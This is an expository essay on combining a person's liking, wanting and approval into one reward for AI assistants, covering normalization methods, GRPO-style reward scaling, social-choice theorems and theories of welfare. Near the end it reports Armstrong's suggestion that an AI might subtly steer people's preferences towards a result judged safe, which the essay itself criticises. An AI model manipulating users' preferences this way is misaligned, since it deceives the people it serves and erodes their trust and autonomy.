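Economists have long had the problem of putting separate utility functions on one scale when comparing people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who chooses between coffee and tea, and Bob, who chooses between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka does to Bob. Someone who is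 unsure which moral theory is right has the same problem when weighing the theories against each other.

Bob has felt both the pleasure and the regret, so he can say how much of one he would trade for the other. This makes comparing sources within one person look easier, but his answer is a stated preference, so it is hardly neutral between approving and the other two. Watching the trades he makes in practice isn't neutral either, because that measures wanting.

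### Range, variance and common states

The simplest way to put the three functions on one scale is *range scaling*, which rescales each one to run from 0 to 1. Liking becomes (1, 0, 0), wanting (1, 0, 0.5) and approving (0, 1, 1). Adding them gives eating sugar a score of 2 and never seeing it a score of 1.5. If approving has a weight of w and the others keep a weight of 1, never seeing sugar scores 0.5 + w, so eating it scores higher only if w is below 1.5.

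We can add an unrelated state in which Bob steals a colleague's wallet. He gives it an approval of −100, while his liking and wanting for it are both 0, which is within their existing ranges. The 15-point difference in approval between eating sugar and not eating it used to be the whole approval range but is now a seventh of it, so approving needs a weight of 10.5 to prevail. Bob's disapproval of sugar therefore loses most of its influence, even though he may never steal the wallet.

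*Variance scaling* divides each function by its standard deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from their average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer this method because they want each theory to have "equal say". A theory that rates all options the same would have no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. Other definitions of distance lead to other methods, including range scaling. A separate argument, based on how much a theory gains when someone becomes slightly more confident in it, also leads to variance scaling.

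Their main objection to range scaling is that it favours theories that put nearly every option at one of two extremes. Someone might have 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad the world can be, with the lower limit at ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying. Range scaling makes one lie as bad under the ban as those ten billion lives are under utilitarianism, so even at 1% confidence the ban stops her from lying to a murderer at her door to save her family. Many people's approval could well have only two levels, with most things either fine or not fine, while pleasure has rare extremes.

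*Anchoring* sets a chosen difference between two states to the same size in every function. This is how the methods compare for Bob:

| Scaling method | Weight approving needs, three states | After adding the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Variance, all states count equally | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| Variance, the theft counts for one part in 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Anchor on eating versus refusing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
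| Anchor on eating versus never seeing | 2 | 2 |

Variance scaling protects against irrelevant states only if rare states count for little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their method needs a measure to weight the options, and suggest taking it from the decision-maker's most basic prior beliefs. A household robot might instead weight states by how often they occur, but then it could change the scale by its own actions, for instance by keeping sugar out of the house.

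Anchors don't move when someone adds a state, but the analyst has to choose them. Refusing versus never seeing can't be an anchor for Bob, because he likes the two equally and approves of them equally. Even an uncontroversial anchor such as a toothache could be unfair. Bob dislikes toothache intensely but may hardly disapprove of himself for having one, so giving his dislike and disapproval of it the same size would inflate everything else he approves or disapproves of. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the same problem in comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism. The total view's verdict prevails on nearly every real question if the analyst makes the two agree about worlds with one person, and the average view's prevails if they agree about worlds with an enormous population.

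All these methods also discard information. Someone whose approval of every state lies between 4.9 and 5.1 barely cares which state occurs, but range scaling gives her approval as much influence as a strong preference.

For an agent that plans ahead, designers must also choose whether to scale its rewards or its long-run values. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, scale long-run values for an agent with several ethical theories. They base the scale on how much the values of the available actions differ within each state, averaged over the states the agent encounters. This suits reward functions learned by IRL, because the bonuses that IRL can't detect shift the values of all actions in a state equally, leaving these differences unchanged.

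### Scaling in the training of language models

Companies that train language models on several rewards at once face a version of Bob's problem. A common algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average from that total and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The model learns to produce more answers like those with high scores.

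Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards before scaling them can lose information. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, if one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other a score of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO scales each reward separately before adding them, so the second answer scores 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. GDPO did better than GRPO in most of their tests on tool use, mathematics and programming.

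Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against applying variance scaling to moral theories within one small set of options at a time. They show that it can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. It also prevents a theory from treating one decision as more important than another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that when the rewards in a group are noisy and close together, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. Rewards based on skin conductance would often be noisy and close together.

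*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simple sum but changes what GRPO divides by. In the paper's worked example, the reward with the largest scale accounts for about 91% of the variance of the sum. The new divisor uses the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on scale. The paper reports better results than GRPO in three kinds of task. However, the divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so the reward with the largest scale still dominates the ranking of those answers, and the method offers little help with Bob.

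Once the rewards are on one scale, changing their weights may still have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model broke the limit, because keeping answers short was so much easier than getting them right. Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct worked better. On problems from a difficult competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for Bob would be to count his enjoyment only in states he approves of.

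### The three formulas of 2018

Nandi borrows several requirements for a merged function from economics, voting theory and constitutional law, and tests the formulas against three of them:

- *unanimity*: if liking, wanting and approving all rank one state above another, the merged function does too
- *veto*: approval, or a set of values that works like a constitution, can overrule the result
- *inequality aversion*: the three functions stay within a certain range of each other

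The simplest formula uses only one function, which is wanting if the aim is to describe how people act and approving if the aim is to describe how they should act. Nandi says both versions have unanimity and a veto. Both do have unanimity, but wanting alone favours eating sugar even though Bob disapproves, so approval has no veto in that version. Approving alone doesn't favour either refusing sugar or never seeing it over the other.

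Another formula penalises each function's squared distance from an ideal of 100:

R = −(100 − liking)² − (100 − wanting)² − (100 − approving)²

Nandi says it respects unanimity and is averse to inequality but gives no veto. However, unanimity holds only up to 100, since a state with 110 for approval, liking and wanting ranks below one with 100 for each. Low approval also acts as a veto of sorts. If a state's approval is below about −73, it always loses to a state with zeros for all three, however much Bob likes and wants the first state.

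Multiplying out the squares shows how weak the aversion to inequality is:

R = 200 × (sum of the three) − (sum of their squares) − 30,000

The sum puts eating sugar 2,000 points ahead of never seeing it, and the squares reduce that lead by only 500. Eating sugar therefore ranks first under the formula, although it is the state in which Bob's three numbers are furthest apart. With an ideal of 20 instead of 100, never seeing sugar would win by 100 points, so the result depends on the ideal, which has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

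The last formula sets the merged value to the lowest of the three numbers if any of them is below −5. Otherwise, it uses approval if approval is below 0, and the average of the three if it is not. Never seeing sugar scores highest, at 1.7, compared with −10 for eating it and −20 for refusing it.

Read literally, this formula breaks unanimity, although Nandi says it meets all three requirements. A state with liking, wanting and approving of (−4, −4, −0.1) scores −0.1, because approval is negative. A state with (−3.9, −3.9, 0.1) is better in all three respects but scores about −2.6, because the formula takes the average when approval is positive. The veto fails too, since a state Bob slightly disapproves of beats one he slightly approves of. Adding 3⅓ points to every average would fix both problems, but the formula would still penalize inequality only through the floor at −5. Above that floor,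 a state with (−4, 100, 0) beats one with 30 on all three.

The thresholds also need a zero point, which ratings don't supply. Adding 12 to Bob's approval of every state leaves the differences between states unchanged, but eating sugar then wins 9 to 5.7. The plain sum at least doesn't have this problem.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a merged function has to be a weighted sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to artificial agents that serve several people or one person's competing interests. The conditions concern gambles:

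1. Each source ranks gambles consistently, in a sense that lets expected utility represent its ranking.
2. The merged ranking is consistent in the same sense.
3. If every source is indifferent between two gambles, so is the merged ranking.

The theorem leaves the weights open, and without a stronger version of the third condition they can even be negative.

Inside one person, the first condition is doubtful for two of the three sources. IRL assumes that wanting ranks gambles consistently, because its standard model describes people as pursuing expected reward. A smile may show how pleasant a state is, but not how a guaranteed pleasure compares with an even chance of a greater one. Approval ratings don't show this kind of preference either. If Bob rates three states 1, 3 and 5, the ratings don't show whether he prefers the middle one to a coin toss between the others. Squaring the ratings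 to get 1, 9 and 25 keeps his ranking of the states, but can change which state scores highest in a weighted sum.

The third condition rules out some reasonable attitudes to inner conflict. Suppose that every evening a coin flip decides whether Bob gets cake, which he enjoys but disapproves of, or salad, which he approves of but doesn't enjoy. Under a second routine, the coin flip decides between a fruit dessert he both enjoys and approves of and a stale snack he neither enjoys nor approves of. If liking and approving are each scored 10 for yes and 0 for no, both average 5 under either routine. Assuming wanting doesn't distinguish the routines either, the merged function must rank them equally. But Bob may well prefer the second routine because it never leaves him torn. A merged function that includes this preference must violate one of Harsanyi's conditions.

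So the theorem doesn't require us to add up liking, wanting and approving. It is more persuasive when each source already provides a ranking of gambles and conflict between sources does no harm in itself.

### Arrow's theorem

Nandi also takes requirements from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rankings without any measure of strength. With such rankings, majority voting between the three sources can fail to produce a consistent order. On a free evening, Alice might like a party most, then television, then work. She might want television most, then work, and the party least because she is shy. She might approve of work most, then the party, then television. Two of the three rankings put the party above television, two put television above work, and two put work above the party.

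Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for merging rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all four of the following conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, and it must rank one option above another whenever every source does. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how the sources rank those two, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Finally, no single source may always determine the result.

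The ban on a single decisive source is much less compelling inside one person, because Alice wrongs nobody by always following her considered judgement, whereas a society that always follows one citizen wrongs the others. The requirement to handle every combination of rankings is also questionable, since what a source ranks highly depends on what the options are like, and a rule doesn't need to cover implausible rankings such as a preference for toothache. But excluding the strangest combinations doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary conflicts like the one over Alice's evening are enough to cause it.

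The usual solution is to give up independence. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend this for a related problem about comparing wellbeing between people, and Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls independence an unfortunate idea. Range and variance scaling both give it up, since they use a third state to judge how much the difference between two others matters. The drawback is that adding a state can reverse a preference between two others. If Bob's approval has a weight of 2, range scaling favours never seeing sugar, but adding the theft makes it favour eating sugar.

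Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance scaling with *Nash voting*, in which each theory gets the same budget of votes and is trained to use it to its own advantage. Irrelevant options affected the outcome less under Nash voting, which they suspect satisfies independence but not unanimity. But a theory with little at stake could still use all its votes, and an option that was every theory's second choice could lose even when it seemed the best compromise.

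### Priority, veto and the worst-off source

*Lexical priority* avoids the problem of units by ranking the sources. The analyst compares approval first and uses the others only to break ties. For Bob, approval rules out eating sugar but leaves the other two states tied. Liking also ties them, so wanting decides in favour of never seeing sugar. However, the smallest difference in approval outweighs any amount of pleasure. If approval is a noisy estimate with several decimal places, exact ties hardly ever occur, so the other two sources almost never affect the result. Rejecting only states whose approval falls below a threshold is less extreme, but someone has to set the threshold.

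*Maximin* chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. With the original numbers, that option is never seeing sugar. After range scaling, each of Bob's three states is the worst for at least one source, so each has a lowest score of 0 and the three tie.

Lexical priority, maximin and rules with thresholds are also difficult to express as a single reward function. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns under several reward functions. They prove that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes all three kinds of rule. Under maximin, for example, the reward may have to depend on what has happened so far,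 because that determines which source is behind.

Nandi's formulas produce a single reward function because they merge the numbers state by state, but the result can differ from applying the same rule to a whole course of events. Merging state by state penalises plans that serve different ends at different times. Suppose a party scores 10 for liking and 0 for approving, an evening at the gym scores 0 and 10, and a quiet walk scores 4 for both. If the rule takes the lower score each evening, a party followed by a gym session gets 0 in total and two walks get 8. If it instead adds up each source's scores over both evenings and takes the lower total, the party and gym session get 10 and the walks get 8.

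An engineer can still write a reward function that makes one particular policy optimal, as long as that policy follows a fixed rule for each state. Skalse and Abate point out that this has limited use, because real agents rarely find the optimal policy and so need a reward that also ranks imperfect policies correctly.

### Different discount factors

Pitis proved a general version of Nandi's point about discount factors. If the sources can have different discount factors, no merged reward that depends only on the current state and action can both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and lead an agent to keep to its plans.

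In Pitis's example, someone chooses every day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the discounted values gives:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so she plays every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

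The solution is to keep a weight for each source and multiply it by that source's discount factor every day. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so she works. With constant discount factors, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so adding time to the state is enough, as Nandi suggested.

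This gives the first day's preferences control over all later ones. If a robot starts counting time in the afternoon, when the dieter plans to skip the cake, it will hold her to that plan in the evening. If it restarts the count every evening, it may serve her cake every night. As a compromise, Pitis proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. If it fades slowly enough, the person in the work-and-play example still plays for one day and then works.

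## Which source should prevail when the conflict is real?

Suppose Bob's ratings, choices and bodily signals are all accurate, and he still enjoys sugar, wants it and disapproves of eating it. Better sensors can't resolve this conflict, and the formulas for merging the three sources only turn it into a question of how to weight them. Someone has to decide what gives one source authority over another. Economists and philosophers have defended several answers, and each has consequences that its supporters find awkward.

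### Following behaviour

The traditional answer in economics is to give people what they choose. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish two reasons for this. One is that choices reveal a person's true objectives. The other is that her choices deserve respect because they are hers, whatever motivated them. The second reason is harder to argue against, because proof that someone ate cake on impulse doesn't show that anyone else was entitled to decide for her.

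Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend standard economics against psychologists and neuroscientists. They argue that economists define a person's welfare by what she would choose, and that economic models make no claims about the brain, so a brain scan can't refute them. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, a critical reply by another economist, accepts their central point that if two fields study different things, results in one can't contradict results in the other. Gul and Pesendorfer also object to economists who act like therapists and try to improve people's goals.

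However, a definition can't settle what a robot should do. If "better for Bob" just means "what Bob would choose", then sugar is better for him by definition, but we can still ask whether the robot should bring it. Gul and Pesendorfer were also writing about economists who study markets and institutions. A household robot has one client and affects his life every day, so its position is much closer to a therapist's. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that even standard economics relies on evidence besides choices, because a theory based only on choice has content that no choice can reveal.

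Behaviour also conflicts with itself, as when the dieter plans to skip the cake and then eats it. The same two economists had proposed a model of this in 2001, in which temptation is unpleasant. Say an apple is worth 3 to Bob in a shop that sells only apples. In a shop that also sells candy, the candy is worth 2 and the apple only 1, because having to resist the candy makes the apple less enjoyable. Bob will buy candy if he enters the second shop, but he would rather go to the first. One consistent set of preferences explains both choices, and the robot should take him to the first shop.

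The model doesn't show which of Bob's choices the robot should respect. Bernheim and Rangel point out that preferences fitted to choices only restate the pattern in those choices. An analyst could explain Bob's behaviour equally well by supposing that he wants different things in the morning and the evening, and then it is no longer clear that the robot should favour what he wants in the morning.

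### Following experience

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) revive this meaning in *Back to Bentham?* as *experienced utility*, an idea the Santiago travel study later borrowed. They contrast it with *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster, and his choices show no preference even though one of them hurts him.

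People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In one experiment, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 69% chose to repeat it.

Most participants felt the pain ease during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that ran up to 14. Of these 21 people, 17 preferred the longer trial. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the *peak-end rule*, the idea that people remember an episode as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore its length. If we assume that pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell steadily, the two trials compare as follows.

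| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average of peak and end | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 510 | 704 |

The case for putting experience ahead of choice is strongest in situations like this one. The participants gained nothing from the extra pain, and people almost always pick the shorter of two such episodes when they see them described side by side.

Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions for judging which episode is better overall. Adding a neutral period to an episode doesn't change its total utility, making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part always improves the whole. These conditions hold exactly when the total is the sum over time of each moment's value, with neutral moments counting as zero and later moments counting as much as earlier ones.

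The neutral point would be useful for reward learning because ratings and choices don't determine the zero of the reward function. Kahneman and colleagues compare the neutral point to temperature. If someone keeps one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different conditions can therefore produce the same neutral feeling.

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Someone inside could feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do these things, not only feel as if we are doing them. If he is right, a robot that maximised the dieter's pleasant experiences would leave out much of what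 she cares about.

One reply is that people may refuse the machine merely because they dislike drastic change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument but does not defeat it, since many others chose to leave.

Kahneman and colleagues say that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has made experience the right criterion. That judgement seems reasonable for cold water but less so for choosing a career. It may also be difficult to score moments separately, because, as *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues, it may be hard to find episodes whose utility doesn't depend on the other episodes in a life. The pleasure of finishing a marathon, for example, would be quite different for someone who hadn't trained for it.

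### Following considered judgement

Perhaps the best argument for letting approval prevail is that, of pleasure, craving and approval, only approval can be based on the whole conflict. Bob can weigh his pleasure and his craving, along with his health and the kind of life he wants, when he decides whether he approves of something, but he can crave it without considering whether he approves.

Few people would defend every hasty opinion, so philosophers usually appeal to an *informed* or *idealised* preference, meaning what someone would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI system might estimate this by modelling a person as a reasoner with limited time and knowledge, then inferring what she would come to want if she thought harder. In 2004, the AI researcher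 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which extends the idea to humanity as a whole.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) gives a milder version, advising regulators to respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are informed and reasonably free of bias. Sunstein treats this only as a presumption, because people can also choose ends that make their lives go badly.

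The main objection is that when people reflect, they tend to describe themselves too favorably. In the afternoon, with no cake in sight, the dieter can easily say that health matters more to her than dessert, but she may be describing the person she would like to be, and she may have forgotten how good cake tastes. Bernheim and Rangel mention the view that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. If that is true, the calm of the afternoon also biases her judgment.

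Defenders can answer that an ideal judge would vividly remember the taste of the cake and would know about her own vanity, but every such repair makes her less like the dieter. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the assumption behind many of these repairs that a rational agent with stable preferences lies beneath a person's mistakes. If no part of Bob has a settled view on how much health a birthday cake is worth, removing his mistakes won't uncover one.

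Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that informed preferences can change for reasons other than better information. Someone may take up an art form to learn to love it, or adopt a new way of life. Her later preferences differ from her earlier ones but aren't better informed, so idealisation can't determine which an assistant should serve.

### Respecting choices unless they rest on a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel want to keep respecting people's choices but discard those that rest on a mistake. They describe each decision by the available options and its *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may influence the person but shouldn't matter to someone deciding on her behalf, such as the time of the decision or the order of items on a menu. They rank one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

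Suppose the dieter picks fruit over cake when she decides in the afternoon, but cake over fruit when she decides in the evening. She never picks a stale biscuit if either is available. Cake and fruit then both rank above the biscuit, but neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such a ranking is never circular, and that any ranking that ordered more pairs of options would contradict some of her choices.

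An analyst can make the ranking more decisive by leaving out some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between, because she didn't notice an option, forgot a relevant fact or predicted the consequences wrongly. For example, many American visitors to Britain have stepped in front of cars after looking only to the left. Their choice isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit, because they hadn't noticed the traffic. Similarly, if someone picks one option when she hears both described, but the other when she has to read part of the description in a dark room, we should trust the first choice.

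Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience to show that a choice was mistaken, but not to replace choice as the measure of welfare. This would give bodily signals a smaller role than they have in most of the research described earlier. An eye tracker might show that Bob never looked at the fruit, which is a reason to ignore his choice of cake, even though it doesn't measure how much he would enjoy either. Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact, but only when nearly all of a person's own choices are suspect, as in severe dementia.

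This approach does little to help the dieter, who knows exactly what cake is and what it does to her. Neither of her choices counts as a mistake, so the framework doesn't resolve the conflict between them. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity as real. They also consider counting only decisions that settle a whole plan at once and ignoring those made step by step. In a standard model of impatience, this rule selects the plan the person prefers at the first moment, which gives her earliest self control over all the later ones, much as in Pitis's example of work and play. This is partly because nobody can choose what she did in the past, so the choices of her later selves provide no evidence of how they would have weighed it.

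### Letting the person's meta-preferences decide

People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing not to crave sugar. Using these to settle a conflict is attractive because the person decides how much authority her cravings and judgements have. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, has published a research agenda along these lines. It aims to build a single utility function from everything a person prefers around one moment.

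1. **Find the comparisons she makes in her own mind.** Armstrong calls these *partial preferences*. "I wish I was rich rather than poor" is one, because it compares two situations that differ in a single respect. Each has a weight for how strongly she holds it.
2. **Work out what they refer to.** A researcher would look for mental variables that reliably predict things in the world, such as a variable that goes with being rich.
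3. **Fill the gaps with short hypothetical questions.** Long questions might lead her to form new preferences. Answers about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.
4. **Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations.** A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
5. **Put them on one scale and add them up by weight.** For preferences about what kind of person she is, Armstrong suggests something closer to taking the lowest score, so that none of them is given up entirely.
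6. **Apply her meta-preferences.** These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.
7. **Apply her preferences about the method itself.** Someone who values a simple moral outlook, for example, would get a process that gives extra weight to simple preferences.
8. **Check the result for disasters.** Some worries, such as a general fear that the whole process might go wrong, don't fit into the earlier steps.

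The sixth step matters most for the dieter. Suppose her desire for cake has a weight of 6 and her desire to be healthy a weight of 4. If her wish not to crave sugar is strong enough to halve the first weight, the desire to be healthy is stronger, by 4 to 3. If that wish is vague and reduces the weight by only a tenth, the desire for cake is still stronger, by 5.4 to 4. A meta-preference doesn't prevail automatically, and Armstrong defends this, arguing that a half-hearted wish to meet some formal standard shouldn't overrule a deep love for another person.

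The method depends on assumptions that Armstrong openly describes as choices. The most important is that comparisons in a person's mind count as her preferences. This assumption avoids the impossibility result, which concerns only behaviour, but nothing about the brain requires anyone to accept the assumption. Others concern how short the hypothetical questions must be, when to add up preferences, and how strong a meta-preference must be before it changes the method. Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one, and hopes that different reasonable assumptions would all avoid disaster. He put the chance that this approach could lead to safe AI at 10% or more.

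One reader of the agenda wanted positive conscious experiences to exist but didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. That reader doubted that standard machine learning could extend such a preference to all possible worlds, and Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. Another reader pointed out that once somebody has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he spoke of constructing a utility function instead of learning one.

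In an exchange about people with terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong said he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may well be sensible, but then the designer's opinion of a person's meta-preferences helps to determine how much they count, and the method was supposed to leave that decision to the person.

### When meta-preferences conflict

The dieter might wish that she craved sugar less, and also wish that she were less strict with herself. Armstrong would combine the two wishes, giving more weight to the more intense one. But a harsh inner critic can produce very intense wishes, and in that case intensity is a poor guide to which wish should prevail.

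Someone could instead ask her which of the two wishes she endorses, but her answer would be another meta-preference, one level up, and she may be divided about that too. Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that choices between choices might contradict each other or run in a circle, and that there is no natural level at which to stop. The timing of the question can also affect the answer. To decide whether her afternoon or evening choice should govern dessert, the dieter has to choose again before dessert arrives. She is then as far from dessert as when she made the afternoon plan, so it would be unsurprising if she favoured the plan.

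Some meta-preferences affect their own weight. A wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a process that favoured simple preferences would give it even more weight. Armstrong prevents such feedback loops by ordering meta-preferences so that each can change only those below it, and by always starting from the same standard method. But that method then settles any disagreement at the top, even for a person who rejects it.

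Many people might reject the result just because a machine had told them what they really want. Armstrong suggests involving them in the process, and suggests that an AI might even subtly steer their preferences towards the result if we were confident the result was safe. One reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. That seems right, and steering would also defeat the purpose of letting the person's own meta-preferences decide.

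### Not building a single function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that there must be one number for how good a situation is. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at serious risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. She may find neither better and yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equal to her, an extra $100 for moving should make her go, but such a small improvement doesn't settle the matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases *preferential gaps* and cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. A reward function can't represent a gap because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

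A single number also hides people's reasons. If Bob refuses cake to protect his teeth, he will probably accept one made without sugar, but if he refuses it to practise self-discipline, he probably won't. His ratings of ordinary cakes could be identical in either case, even though the right choice for him would differ when a new option appears.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as health or friendship. She then trades these values off where she can, leaving some pairs of options unranked, and finally she acts. One way to implement this is *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which each state has a list of rewards instead of a single reward. With Bob's earlier numbers, such a learner could rule out seeing sugar and refusing it, because never seeing sugar scores the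 same on liking and approving and higher on wanting. It could not rank eating sugar against never seeing it, because eating it scores higher on two of the three and lower on the other.

Designers can hold that pleasure and approval are incommensurable even though a robot that buys the cake has in effect put pleasure above approval. The robot can often leave the decision to Bob, and an action taken under pressure needn't reflect a general ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price.

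For broader assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the person's preferences as the target with the standards of a *role*. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, recognises when a choice is hard, and helps her make it without pretending to know the answer. It gives her values more weight than a passing request, doesn't manipulate them, and refuses to harm others. Roles help explain why a waiter should bring the dieter the cake she orders, while a nutritionist she has hired might remind her of her plan. However, people also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards. This still requires a value judgement, but people would make it publicly instead of hiding it in a formula as a weight.

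### An addict and a reader of romance novels

Applying these answers to two people makes it easier to see where they differ. The first is an addict who craves a drug, no longer enjoys it and disapproves of taking it. The second is Tom, who buys a romance novel most weekends, loves reading it and then throws it away in shame. On reflection, he thinks a serious man shouldn't read such books, although he knows they harm nobody and his friends wouldn't mind. Each man asks a household robot to do his shopping.

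| What prevails | The addict | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Buy the drug, unless other choices of his count against it | Buy the novels |
| Experience | Don't buy it, provided that the benefits of stopping outlast withdrawal | Buy them, if the pleasure outweighs the shame |
| Considered judgement | Don't buy it | Don't buy them, unless an ideal judge would feel no shame |
| Choices free of mistakes | Don't buy it, if craving distorts his judgement of the options | No answer |
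| Meta-preferences | Don't buy it, if his wish to be free of the craving is strong enough | Depends on whether he would rather lose the taste or the shame |
| The role of a good assistant | Refuse, and help him to get treatment if he wants it | Let him decide, and be discreet |

Only the simplest form of revealed preference clearly implies that the addict prefers to buy the drug. Even its defenders could point to other things he does, such as giving his bank card to his sister or booking a place in a clinic. Under the model of temptation, these actions would be evidence that he prefers to have no access to the drug.

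Judging by experience is less straightforward than it seems, because quitting is painful. Suppose each day on the drug scores −2, each of ten days of withdrawal scores −8, and each day after that scores 0. The ten days of withdrawal then total 60 points less than ten days on the drug, and he needs another 30 days to make up the difference at 2 points a day. A robot that looked only a week ahead would keep giving him the drug. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglect of duration also helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction, since they may remember the intense highs and overlook the long stretches of mild misery.

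Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use damages a brain system that predicts rewards from cues, so choices made in the presence of those cues rest on bad information. They think analysts should discard those choices and rely on ones made away from the cues, such as a decision to enter treatment. But if Robinson and Berridge are right, craving needn't involve a false prediction. An addict may know that the drug will bring him no pleasure and take it anyway. Testing only for misinformation would not exclude his choice. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this case in a footnote, where they say that impairments that stop people from carrying out what they want to do may also be relevant. That addition seems necessary, but it requires a way to distinguish what the addict wants to do from what he does.

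The addict is still a fairly easy case because pleasure and approval agree. In Tom's case they conflict, and his disapproval seems mistaken. Those who favour considered judgement would struggle to dismiss his shame as not a genuine judgement, perhaps because he absorbed it from a stern father, since most people absorbed their better values from someone too. Tom also has no false beliefs for an ideal judge to correct. If we require the ideal judge to feel no shame about harmless pleasures, we build our own opinion into the definition.

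Bernheim and Rangel's answer depends on what else Tom chooses. If he would order a history book on Monday to read at the weekend but would buy a romance on Saturday, his choices conflict and neither rests on a mistake. The argument that people think too abstractly about future pleasures suggests trusting his Saturday choice. But the same argument would favour the dieter's evening choice of cake, and an addict who still enjoyed his drug could use it to defend taking the drug.

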